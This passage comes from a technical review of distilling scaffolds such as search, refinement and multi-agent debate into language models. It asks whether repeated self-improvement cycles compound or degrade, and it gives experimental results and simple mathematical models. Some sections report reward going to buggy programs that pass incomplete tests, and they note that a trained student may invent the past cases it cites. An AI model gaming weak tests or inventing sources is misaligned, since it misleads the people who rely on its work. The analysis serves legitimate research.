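A student can do well on some of these and badly on others. AlphaGo Zero, for example, improved greatly both with and without search, but its network alone remained far weaker than the network with search.

### Small models that learn to search

Gai and colleagues tested whether a student alone can match its teacher. They trained tiny models from scratch, each with two layers and about 680,000 weights, so that they could control everything the models learned. One task was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, with every opening bracket closed correctly. The other was Sokoban on a 5×5 grid with one box. Each task had a familiar version that resembled the training data and an unfamiliar version, with different bracket frequencies or longer Sokoban solutions.

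The first scaffold was a backtracking procedure. The model proposes a move, and a verifier estimates the model's chance of finishing correctly before and after it. Apart from a small minimum, the scaffold undoes the move with probability

1 − (chance after the move ÷ chance before the move)

If a move lowers the chance from 60% to 15%, for example, the scaffold undoes it three times in four.

The second scaffold, used only for Sokoban, was A*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a queue of positions and continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and the box's distance from its target. The model picks the two most promising moves from each position. With A*, it solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones.

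The students learned to write out the teacher's whole search, including its dead ends, and then worked without a scaffold or verifier. Students trained from scratch on these records did worse than the original model. Students that started from the original model performed about as well as it did, so they retained almost none of the teacher's gain.

Gai and colleagues tried to fix this by varying the number of search records from 1,000 to 20,000, the length of training, the mix of puzzles and the format of the backtracking records. They also mixed in ordinary solutions, which repaired the damage from training on search records alone but did not lift the student above the original model. No version enabled a student to match a teacher of the same size.

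When the students were made larger and the teacher stayed the same, the largest students overtook the backtracking teacher on both versions of Sokoban. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13. But a larger model may simply be better at the puzzles, so overtaking a small teacher doesn't prove that the student learned to search.

A simpler scaffold was also easier to learn. In this one, a verifier flags a mistake in the bracket string, and the scaffold deletes the last four brackets and lets the model try again. The student learned to write an undo marker itself, although outside code still did the deleting. This table gives the share of correct strings:

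| System | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Teacher with a perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| Student trained on familiar strings only | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Student trained on a mix with 25% unfamiliar strings | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Student trained to undo random errors | 96.3% | 68.3% |

Gai and colleagues conclude that the student recovers the teacher's accuracy on familiar strings. Measured against a teacher with a perfect verifier, however, the best student retained only 47% of a small gain on familiar strings and 12% of the gain on unfamiliar ones. The model learned about as much from undoing errors that a program had inserted at random as it did from the teacher's records.

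A third experiment varied how much reasoning a model wrote down. The model evaluated arithmetic expressions with 20 operations and learned to write the first L steps before answering. A scaffold that checked 16 candidates for each step kept accuracy high for every L. Without the scaffold, the model was far less accurate when L was small and caught up only when it wrote at least 19 of the 20 steps. The experiment didn't test distillation, because it only compared a model with and without a scaffold, but it shows that writing out the steps can make up for not having the scaffold.

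### A tree of solutions in competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues then used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, and a scaffold called Branching. In the largest version of Branching, the model writes 64 solutions to a problem, merges them in groups of four into 16 new solutions, and keeps merging until one remains, which takes 85 calls to the model. The student learns to write the whole transcript, from the first attempts to the final solution, in a single pass.

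On 500 test problems, the original model scored about 31%, the 85-call teacher scored 43.6%, and the student levelled off near 36%, keeping about 40% of the teacher's gain. With small trees, the student recovered most of the gain. As the trees grew, the teacher kept improving but the student did not, and with three levels of merging the student's accuracy collapsed. Long transcripts may be part of the reason, because an error anywhere in dozens of solutions can lead to mistakes in everything that follows.

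The students were fine-tuned through an adapter, a small set of added weights. Raising the adapter's rank, which sets how many weights it has, improved the score by only 2.2 points, and training all the model's weights also made little difference. A student with 4 billion weights outscored the teacher, but a larger model can outscore a smaller scaffolded model without learning from it. In other mathematics tests, by Wu and colleagues in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, untrained Qwen3-4B scored 55.8 alone, while Qwen3-1.7B scored only 39.7 with a scaffold. The 4B student's result therefore shows that a bigger model can replace a scaffold, but it is weak evidence that bigger students learn more from one.

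Some transcripts are too long for a model to imitate. The developers of QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model that writes proofs, built a scaffold that raised its score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9% by using about 22 times more tokens. Gai and colleagues tried Branching on the same model and found no clear gain with five to seven calls. Forty calls helped, but they produced a transcript of about 1.4 million tokens, and the model can read only 262,000 at once. A trainer could still train the model on the final proofs alone.

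### What the mathematics rules out

Gai and colleagues argue that a student may fail because it cannot represent the scaffold's computation, however well it is trained. Their example is the task of deciding whether any route leads from one given place to another on a map of one-way streets.

The scaffold needs the model only for simple lookups, such as whether a street runs from A to B. The scaffold keeps a list of the places it has reached, looks up which streets lead out of them, and adds any new places until it finds no more. This procedure, called breadth-first search, takes at most N² lookups on a map with N places, or 10,000 for 100 places, and always gives the right answer.

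A student without the scaffold has to read the whole map and answer directly. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the map. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, any problem such a network can solve in one pass belongs to TC0, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve without growing unreasonably large.

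The route problem belongs to another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it always guesses correctly. To find a route, the machine needs to remember little more than its current place, because it can guess the next street each time. The route problem is also as hard as any in NL, so if a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 circuits could solve every NL problem. Most researchers believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer the route question correctly for every map in a single pass.

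The proof also covers students that reason briefly before answering. Their chain of thought can grow with the logarithm of the input length, gaining a fixed number of tokens each time the input doubles. With two possible symbols, a chain of 20 tokens has about a million possible versions. A circuit can check all of them at once with only two more layers, so a short chain doesn't take the student outside TC0.

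The argument doesn't apply to a long chain, because the number of possible versions of the chain grows too quickly for a circuit of reasonable size to check them all. The student can then write out the search one street at a time. So the theorem rules out a student that answers quickly, but not one that reasons at length, as many current models do.

The theorem is also a limited explanation of the experimental evidence. It applies to any fixed number of layers, so it can't explain why a 4B student succeeds where a 1.7B student fails. The Sokoban students wrote out their searches in full, so the limit on short reasoning probably isn't why they failed either. The theorem is about getting every possible map right as maps grow without limit, but a student could match its teacher's average score on ordinary problems while failing on some rare ones.

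### When the student overtakes its teacher

Wu and colleagues report much better results with a simpler scaffold. The model solves a mathematics problem, then solves it again ten times, each time with its previous solution in the prompt. The prompt labels that solution "a previous attempt" without indicating whether it is right. Telling the model to check and correct the solution, or showing it only the previous answer, worked less well.

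Training uses on-policy context distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with one of the student's solutions in its prompt. The student sees either no solution or only an earlier one, so the student learns both to answer and to refine. The latest version of the student generates the solutions, so the ones the teacher sees improve during training. No step uses the correct answers.

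This table gives average accuracy over five competition sets, with the retained share calculated from the first three scores:

| Model | Original alone | Original with refinement | Student alone | Student with refinement | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 50.5 | 146% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 66% |

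Without refinement, the smallest student beat its teacher, and the other two kept about two thirds to three quarters of the gain from refinement. All three beat their teachers by 5 to 11 points when they also used refinement. Refinement added about 8 points to each student, compared with 5 to 9 points for the original models, so the scaffold was still useful after training. According to Wu and colleagues, this kind of training in theory moves the first attempt towards the result of endless refinement.

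The reported average improvement of 13.9 points is the difference between the student with refinement and the original model without it. Refinement accounts for 6.6 of those points before any training. The student alone is 5.8 points better than the original model alone, and the student with refinement is 7.3 points better than the teacher.

The teacher's improvement seems to depend on training with solutions from the latest student. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on solutions from the original model throughout, the student with refinement scored 74.4 on the 2026 AIME competition, slightly below the original teacher's 76.7. With the latest student's solutions, it scored 83.3. On the HMMT 2026 competition, it scored 47.7 with the original model's solutions and 51.5 with the latest student's, compared with 50.5 for the original teacher.

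These students also trained on the test questions, although without the answers. That is legitimate if the aim is to do better on a known set of questions, but it makes the retained shares hard to compare with others. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 alone, it retained 32% of the refinement gain on three other sets, compared with 83% when it trained on each set's own questions. Training on HMMT 2026 gave 33% on three other sets, compared with 68%. Training on more questions might transfer better, since each of these students had only about 30.

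The test sets are just as small, so one question is worth about three points on its set. The retained share of 146% is especially sensitive to small changes in score because it is calculated from a scaffold gain of only 4.9 points. If the 1.7B teacher had scored three points higher, the share would have been 91%. Wu and colleagues say they average 12 runs, but all 15 scores used to calculate the column for students with refinement correspond to a whole number of correct answers. Averages of 12 runs would rarely do that, so these scores may be noisier than the others.

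Majority voting, a different scaffold, also gives a less favourable result. On AIME 2026, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's single answers from 66.6% to 71.4%. But when the model answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 80% both before and after training. After training, the vote corrected two of the six questions it had previously got wrong, so it must have missed two that it had previously got right. A cycle that used voting as its scaffold would therefore have started its next round with a teacher no more accurate than before.

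Several differences could explain why Wu and colleagues' students did so much better than those of Gai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' students could write up to 38,912 tokens per answer, whereas Gai and colleagues turned off Qwen3's long reasoning mode. A student that can reason at length can check its work and start again, even without a scaffold. The refinement scaffold Wu and colleagues used also passes on only one solution at a time, and the students learned from corrections to their own writing, so they never had to reproduce a whole search. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time.

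### Which procedures a model can absorb

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2024) tested one training method on several multi-step procedures. The title uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). The researchers ran a model through each procedure on unlabelled examples, kept the results that repeated runs agreed on, and trained the model to give the final result directly, without the intermediate steps.

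Distillation worked for three procedures. One removes biased or irrelevant text from a question before answering it, one rephrases the question, and one grades an answer against separate criteria and merges the results. The students did better than the original model answering directly, and they used less compute than the full procedures. Some also beat their teachers. The Decoder reported that the method failed for chain of thought on mathematics problems.

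This pattern fits the results from Gai and colleagues. Rephrasing a question takes one extra step, whereas each step of a long calculation depends on the result of the one before. But Snell and colleagues had already trained a small model to add eight-digit numbers without writing any steps, so a model may be able to learn a narrow calculation in its weights with enough practice, even if it can't learn mathematical reasoning in general that way.

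*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) sorts scaffolds by where their benefit comes from. A scaffold that only organises the model's thinking, such as by making it plan before solving, should be fully distillable. If a scaffold also looks up stored examples, the student can learn how to use them but not what they contain. Live web searches and code execution provide information that the student can't produce alone, so their results can't be distilled. Zhao and colleagues suggest predicting how well distillation will work by removing the extra information from the scaffold and checking how much of its gain remains.

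They tested this on Qwen3-8B with a scaffold that retrieves similar labelled cases, drafts an answer, then looks for cases that support or challenge the draft. One task was to name the criminal charge in a Chinese legal case, and the other to classify a chemical reaction:

| System | Legal charges (F1 score) | Chemical reactions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Original model with scaffold | 60.2 | 79.0 |
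| Reinforcement learning, no scaffold | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Student alone | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| Student with scaffold | 68.4 | 83.6 |

The retained shares are 288% and 124%, but most of this improvement can't be credited to the scaffold. Training used about 10,000 labelled examples for each task, and reinforcement learning on the same examples also beat the scaffolded model. The student beat reinforcement learning by 7.1 points on legal charges and only 0.8 on chemical reactions. Zhao and colleagues also reported each method's best test score from any point in training, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the trained models.

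This student beat its teacher both with and without the scaffold, but the scaffold made it worse and narrowed its lead. In one case, a man died of a heart attack after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. The student working alone included that charge in its answer. With the scaffold, it saw five similar cases that all involved intentional injury, and it dropped the correct charge. If the developer repeated the training cycle, the old scaffold would no longer improve the student, so the developer would need a new one.

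The student also learned from the scaffold to cite past cases. By the end of training, at least 90% of its sampled explanations cited a specific past case or example, even though its prompt contained none. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the student had learned to reason by comparison. But it had no way to look up the cases it cited, and it may have invented some of them.

On mathematics, planning before solving raised the original model's average from 25.6% to 43.5% with one attempt per problem. The student solved 69.5% of the problems within eight attempts and 69.1% when it also used the scaffold, so again the scaffold no longer helped. How much of the scaffold's original gain the student retained is unknown, because scores from one attempt and eight attempts aren't comparable.

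### From several agents to one

Some scaffolds have several copies of a model debate a problem. Each copy reads the others' reasoning and revises its own, which can catch mistakes but multiplies the compute required. *Chain-of-Agents* (2025) combined distillation from multi-agent systems with reinforcement learning to train one model to do the work of several agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) instead turns each agent's role into a skill that one model can select. This requires no training, but the instructions for each skill stay outside the weights.

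In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of Qwen3-32B debate questions in mathematics and medicine. They kept reasoning that led to a correct answer, preferring cases where a copy had corrected its own initial mistake. They then trained smaller models in three ways. The first method trained them to imitate the reasoning, and the second trained them to imitate several different solutions to each problem. The third used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a separate model trained to score each reasoning step.

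The students improved by 4.8% on average and came close to the multi-agent system. The reward method was the most consistent. The students also checked intermediate steps more often, according to a language model's grades of their reasoning. But the main students had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, while each copy in the debate had 32 billion, so some of the gain probably came from imitating a larger model rather than from the debate.

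A comparison on GSM8K, a test of about 1,300 grade-school math problems, suggests that the debate itself may contribute little. The reward method raised the score by 1.62%, while on-policy self-distillation without debate raised it by 0.99%. With AgentVerse, another method of coordinating agents, the best student improved from 88.17% to 88.53%. At that level, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points due to chance.

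Adding agents to the debate helped only if the student was large enough to learn from them. A student with 8 billion parameters improved modestly as the debate grew from 5 agents to 20, with smaller gains at each step. A student with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing beyond 5 agents and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the small model couldn't absorb the longer and more varied reasoning that larger debates produce.

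## In theory, when does repeating the cycle compound, level off or degrade?

A student that keeps most of its teacher's gain can go back into the scaffold, but the next cycle may add more, add less or do harm. Simple mathematical models show what each outcome requires. In most of these models, the outcome depends on how well the cycle separates right answers from wrong ones, which real verifiers do imperfectly.

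### Repeating an imperfect filter

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a model gets 30% of its answers right. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so 56% of the kept answers are right. A student that reproduced the kept answers exactly would be right 56% of the time. Filtering that student's answers the same way would bring the next student to 79%, and the one after that to 92%.

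The pattern is simpler in odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

odds after n cycles = starting odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.3)^n

Each cycle triples the odds of a correct answer, so repeating it eventually produces a nearly perfect student, even with this unreliable verifier. The verifier only needs to accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

If each cycle triples a model's odds of success, a success rate of 1% rises to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and then 88%. The percentage-point gains grow for the first five cycles, which counts as compounding, and then shrink, even though the effect on the odds stays the same. A few cycles of growing gains may therefore be the lower half of an S-shaped curve that has yet to level off.

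Reinforcement learning depends on the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates for right answers (0.9) and wrong answers (0.3). If p is the share of right answers, the average reward is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.6p. The constant doesn't affect training, so the verifier's errors shrink the learning signal to 0.6 of its full size without changing its direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, calls this difference Youden's index. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), wrong answers die out when the index is above zero, and errors mainly affect how long training takes. When the index is zero, training has no direction, and when it is below zero, wrong answers take over.

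The best verifier can therefore differ between the two training methods. A strict verifier that accepts 30% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by ten in each round of filtering. But its index for reinforcement learning is only 0.27, less than half that of the lenient verifier. It also discards 70% of the right answers, so filtering with it requires many more samples.

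Experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggest that random verifier errors do limited damage. The best average score on unit tests during training was 0.892 when the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. At 50%, where the verifier is no better than a coin flip, the score was still 0.781, which probably reflects what the model could already do. Most settings had only one run, and taking the best score from each run makes noisy runs look better than they were.

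### When the verifier keeps making the same mistake

The calculation above assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, but real verifiers often miss particular kinds of error. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs for a task are right, and the tests accept 90% of these. Another 10% have a bug that the tests never catch, and the remaining 60% have other faults, which the tests miss 18% of the time. Overall, the tests still accept 90% of right programs and about 30% of wrong ones, as before.

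| Completed cycles | Right answers, random errors | Right answers, one blind spot | Answers accepted, one blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 76% |
| 2 | 79% | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | 92% | 68% | 92% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% | 94% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 51% | 95% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 27% | 97% |

The first cycle gives the same result in both cases. With the blind spot, accuracy peaks after three cycles and then falls, because the verifier always accepts the buggy programs but rejects a tenth of the right ones. Each cycle therefore slightly raises the ratio of buggy programs to right ones. The acceptance rate rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only that would miss the decline.

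If the tests accepted every correct program, the ratio of correct programs to buggy ones would stay at three to one, and accuracy would level off at 75%. So occasionally rejecting good answers is harmless when errors are random, but when some wrong answer always passes, it can make accuracy decline instead of levelling off.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with a real set of incomplete tests. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in any of three model families, and in one they became slightly rarer. This is consistent with tests that rarely reject a correct program. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on tasks whose tests could be predicted to be weak, a pattern that an average error rate would not reveal.

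*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that models acting as judges tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones, for example because the format is unexpected. One remedy the paper tests is to have a small model recheck the answers that the rule-based checker rejects, which mostly helps recover right answers. Catching wrong answers that a verifier consistently accepts requires a different check, because more samples from the same verifier will contain the same mistake.

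### Refinement without a verifier

Some scaffolds don't filter answers at all. In the refinement scaffold that Wu and colleagues distilled, the model solves a problem again with its previous solution in the prompt. They describe the process with two numbers: the fix rate f, which is the chance that a refinement corrects a wrong answer, and the break rate b, which is the chance that it spoils a right one. If a is the current accuracy,

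next accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

If each refinement fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones, accuracy levels off at f ÷ (f + b), where the number of answers fixed equals the number broken. With f = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the limit is 67%. A model that starts at 35% reaches 44.5% after one refinement, then 51%, 56% and 59%. Each refinement closes 30% of the remaining distance to the limit.

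At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would get worse. Its first refinement would fix a fifth of the wrong answers and break a tenth of the right ones, leaving it at 76%, and further steps would take it down towards 67%. Wu and colleagues observed a mild case of this when they gave Qwen3-4B a solution to an unrelated question. At each step, the model fixed 14.4% of wrong answers and broke 13.8% of right ones, and its accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.6%.

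Distillation is another way to get the gains of repeated refinement. In each cycle, a frozen copy of the original model refines the student's solution, and the student learns to produce the refined solution on its first attempt. If the student learns this exactly, its first attempt after one cycle is as good as the original model's second attempt. After four cycles, it is as good as the original's fifth, or 59% in the example.

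The student also learns to refine. Its training target for one refinement is the result of that refinement followed by another from the original model, so each of its refinements gains one original step per cycle. Wu and colleagues prove that after n cycles of exact learning,

the student's k-th attempt = the original model's (n + 1)k-th attempt

where "=" means that the two have the same probabilities for every solution. After four cycles, the student's second attempt therefore matches the original's tenth, which is right 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also train the first attempt on a teacher that has seen an already refined solution. With the weights they use, this would bring the example's first attempt to about 65% after four cycles, compared with 59% without it.

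But the limit is still 67%, and in this model no number of cycles takes the student past it. Training does let the student reach the limit with fewer attempts, which could save a lot of computation. Each cycle closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so each gain is smaller than the last, and the scaffold adds less as the student approaches the limit.

### What could raise the limit

If learning is exact, replacing the frozen teacher with the latest student would not change the limit. One refinement by the student is equivalent to several consecutive refinements by the original model, so the updated teacher would reach the same limit sooner.

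The limit rises only if the fix rate rises relative to the break rate. An outside check, such as running tests, could bring this about. If tests caught half of the refinements that would spoil a right answer, the break rate in the example would fall to 0.05 and the limit would rise to 80%. If they caught all of them, the limit would be 100%, at least for questions the model has some chance of fixing.

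Learning could also transfer between questions, because real models use the same weights for all of them. Training on corrections of one algebraic mistake might raise the fix rate on problems outside the training set. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes the student can store a separate set of probabilities for each question. Imperfect learning can also lower the limit, for example if the student learns the teacher's tendency to change right answers.

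When Wu and colleagues trained only the refinement step, Qwen3-4B's first attempts on the 2026 AIME competition also improved, from 65.0% to 69.4%. In theory, first attempts should not have changed, so the learning was not exact. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to first attempts and refinement sharing weights.

It is less clear whether the limit itself moved. The limit calculated from the untrained model's fix and break rates on two competitions averages 65.4%. The trained model scored 67.4% after ten refinements, but on about 60 questions that 2-point difference is little more than one question. The prediction for the untrained model was also off by 1.8 points. At the measured rates, ten refinements should have brought the untrained model to only about 59%, but it reached 63.6%, so the rates probably weren't constant.

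The student's first attempts averaged 59.6% after 100 training updates. Exact learning would have brought them almost to the limit by then, so a real update achieves much less than the theorem's idealised cycle.

### When the model checks its own answers

An outside check is not always available, and many proposed loops use the model itself as the verifier. This can work if judging an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage as the generation-verification gap:

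gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

In the example with acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the gap starts at 26 points. Song and colleagues show that one cycle improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever the student fails to learn. Gains therefore compound only if the gap persists as the model improves.

One reason to expect the accuracy gap between accepted answers and the rest to close is that training makes the model produce more of the answers it already accepts, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones it can't recognise. In the blind-spot table, accepted answers are no more accurate than the rest after three cycles (the gap is slightly negative), even though about a third of all answers are wrong. At a gap of zero, selecting answers with the verifier no longer provides a useful training signal, even if the model could still improve.

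Song and colleagues saw the gap close in this way with Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics, falling almost to zero within two or three rounds. Models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights levelled off at similar rates. The smaller models at first improved by more than the gap predicted because they had learned to put the answer in the required format, which can't be distinguished from better reasoning by scores alone.

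The size of the gap also depends on the task. For trivia questions, it was under one point at every model size, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. A Qwen-2 model with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, but the answers it accepted were right about 26% of the time. The 7-billion-weight version had no gap, apparently because it couldn't reliably check a Sudoku grid, even though doing so is simple in principle.

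Better models may therefore be able to run such loops on more tasks. In mathematics, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. A loop does not automatically benefit from this trend, because a few rounds of fine-tuning on filtered answers don't have the same effect as ten times as much pre-training. When Song and colleagues used separate models to generate and verify, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator. To compound, a loop would have to improve the model's ability to judge answers at least as fast as its ability to produce them, and training only on answers doesn't ensure this.

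Combining checks can filter answers better than using one alone. When the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model verified its answers in three different ways, the gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points for each method alone and 3.7 points when it kept only answers that passed all three. Errors that all three methods miss will still get through. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current models.

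*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes a similar loop in terms of uncertainty. Solver uncertainty is how improbable the model finds its ordinary answers, and verifier uncertainty is how improbable it finds the answer it picks as the best of several attempts. Training on the picked answers directly lowers verifier uncertainty. Both measure only the model's confidence, so the loop can reduce them by making the model more certain of a wrong answer.

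### Sharpening

A model can't gain information about the outside world by processing its own outputs, but it can still improve. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing what a model contains from what it can easily produce. Training shifts the model towards the responses it would itself rate most highly, a process the paper calls sharpening.

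In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the model gives to a whole response. Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most probable response. Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After "B", it continues in one particular way 90% of the time, which gives that response a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most likely token leads to "A" and a 6% response, but drawing several complete responses and comparing their probabilities will usually find the 36% one.

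Sharpening trains the model on responses found by drawing many samples and comparing them. Once the best response has a probability above 50%, every token in it must also be more likely than not, so the model can now find that response in one pass by choosing the most likely token at each step.

This is useful only if probable responses tend to be good. In a comparison of seven models on six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that picking the most probable of 50 responses often improved accuracy over choosing one token at a time. They also found that training could transfer some of this benefit into the weights.

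How much sampling this takes depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, which is one divided by the probability of the best response, averaged over all questions. In the example above, coverage is about 2.8. If the best response to every question had a probability of one in a million, coverage would be a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to coverage. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes do better, but only if the problem has enough structure for the model to learn about other responses from the ones it tries.

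Sharpening converges because its target, the original model's most probable response to each question, is fixed. A student that already gives that response every time gains nothing from another round. The theory leaves open whether learning from other questions could give the model a better target.

If the most probable response is wrong, sharpening does harm. Suppose the 36% response in the example is a mistake and the right answer is among the responses that begin with "A". A fully sharpened model would never give the right answer. Majority voting carries a similar risk, which Wu and colleagues measured on the six AIME questions that Qwen3-4B's vote got wrong before training. The original model answered them correctly in 5.7% of attempts. After training with two methods guided by the majority answer, it did so in 2.3% of attempts with one and 2.1% with the other. Six questions are too few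 for a precise estimate, but the decline fits the theory.

### Model collapse

Repeated training can also degrade a model even if the verifier makes no errors. In model collapse, which became widely known through work by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, each generation of a model learns mainly from the previous generation's outputs and gradually loses rare but valid possibilities.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) distinguish two cases in which a student is trained to imitate its predecessor. With unlimited samples and exact learning, the student becomes identical to its predecessor, so it neither improves nor collapses. With limited samples, some rare responses don't appear. A student that matched those samples exactly would never produce the missing responses, and neither would any later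 student.

One way to measure variety is the chance that two independent answers differ. If every student matches N samples from its predecessor, then on average

variety after a cycle = variety before × (1 − 1/N)

With a million samples, the loss of variety per cycle is negligible. With eight samples per problem, about half of the variety is gone after five cycles. Language models don't copy their training samples this exactly, so real losses may be slower. But a verifier that filters the samples leaves fewer of them, and the lost variety includes rare solutions that later cycles would have needed.

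Critics of the more alarming predictions argue that few developers would discard all their original data in every generation. Zenil and colleagues model training in which each round includes a share α of real data. The difference between the trained model and the real data is then multiplied by 1 − α each round. With 10% real data, about a tenth of the original difference remains after 22 rounds.

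The difference still disappears even if the share of real data falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough, as with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the difference remains. With limited samples, the sample size must also grow fast enough to keep random errors small compared with the correction. Zenil and colleagues cite other research in which keeping older data prevented the decline that occurred when each generation's data replaced it. Song and colleagues cite work in which a reliable verifier prevented the decline.

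Mixing in real data prevents a decline by pulling the model back towards that data, but it provides no way to surpass the people who wrote it. A verifier can do more, because it can select answers that are better than the average in any existing collection. It doesn't restore lost variety, though, so a loop may need both real data and a verifier.

### Closed loops and outside evidence

Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment, without language models, on what outside evidence adds. A program started with eight known digits from a sequence of ones and zeros and had to work out which of 11,250 simple rules had generated the sequence. In each of 14 cycles, it added one more digit to its evidence and reconsidered its choice of rule.

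The experiment compared three sources for the new digit. In the closed loop, the program used its own prediction. In another version, it received the true digit at a random position. In the last, it chose the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most, then received the true digit there. This table shows the results for 48 hidden rules:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified exactly |
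|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digit, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digit, chosen position | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's chosen rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted. The closed loop was therefore always consistent with its own evidence, but its predictions stayed little better than chance. The verified loop found the rule after about 5 cycles on average when it chose useful questions, compared with 7 when it used random positions.

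The contrast is large partly because of the experiment's design. The "verifier" supplied true digits, so two of the programs received new data and the third received none. A verifier for a language model usually only accepts or rejects an answer, which provides much less information. The right rule was also always among the candidates, whereas a language model may have no good solution to select. The experiment is an example of why agreement with self-generated evidence is a poor measure of progress, but we can't tell from it how much a real verifier would help.

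Whether a cycle is closed in this sense doesn't depend on how much of the data the model generates. AlphaGo Zero produced all of its own games, but the rules of Go decided who won. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from strongest (formal proof checkers) to weakest (a model's assessment of itself), and report stronger demonstrated self-improvement where the verifier is stronger.

They also distinguish improvement against a fixed outside standard, which converges, from a process that changes its own standard as it goes. A fixed standard keeps the loop from drifting, but the loop eventually has nothing more to learn from it. Letting the loop rewrite the standard removes both that limit and the protection against drift.

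### Conditions for each outcome

Gains can compound, at least for a while, if all of these hold:

- The verifier can still tell right answers from wrong ones after the model's typical mistakes have changed.
- New problems keep arriving that the teacher can sometimes solve and the student usually can't.
- The scaffold helps the trained model at least as much as it helped the previous one, and the student keeps a similar share of the benefit.
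- The model retains enough variety to find unusual solutions.

Gains level off if any one of these holds and nothing makes the model worse:

- The problem set is fixed, and the model already solves the problems it can learn from.
- Training only reproduces what the original model would reach with more attempts.
- The model's remaining errors are ones that its verifier can't detect.

Performance degrades if any one of these is strong enough to outweigh what the model learns:

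- The verifier accepts some kind of wrong answer more often than right ones.
- Refinement breaks more right answers than it fixes wrong ones.
- Training reinforces the model's most common answer on questions where that answer is wrong.
- Each generation replaces its predecessor's data with a small sample of its own outputs.

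## What happens in experiments that repeat the cycle?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* that most work on distilling extra context stops after one cycle. They ran three cycles, as did Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *ReSAIL*. Both groups found that common methods could end up with worse results than they had after the first cycle. Other loops kept improving for three or more cycles.

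### A collapse in the third cycle

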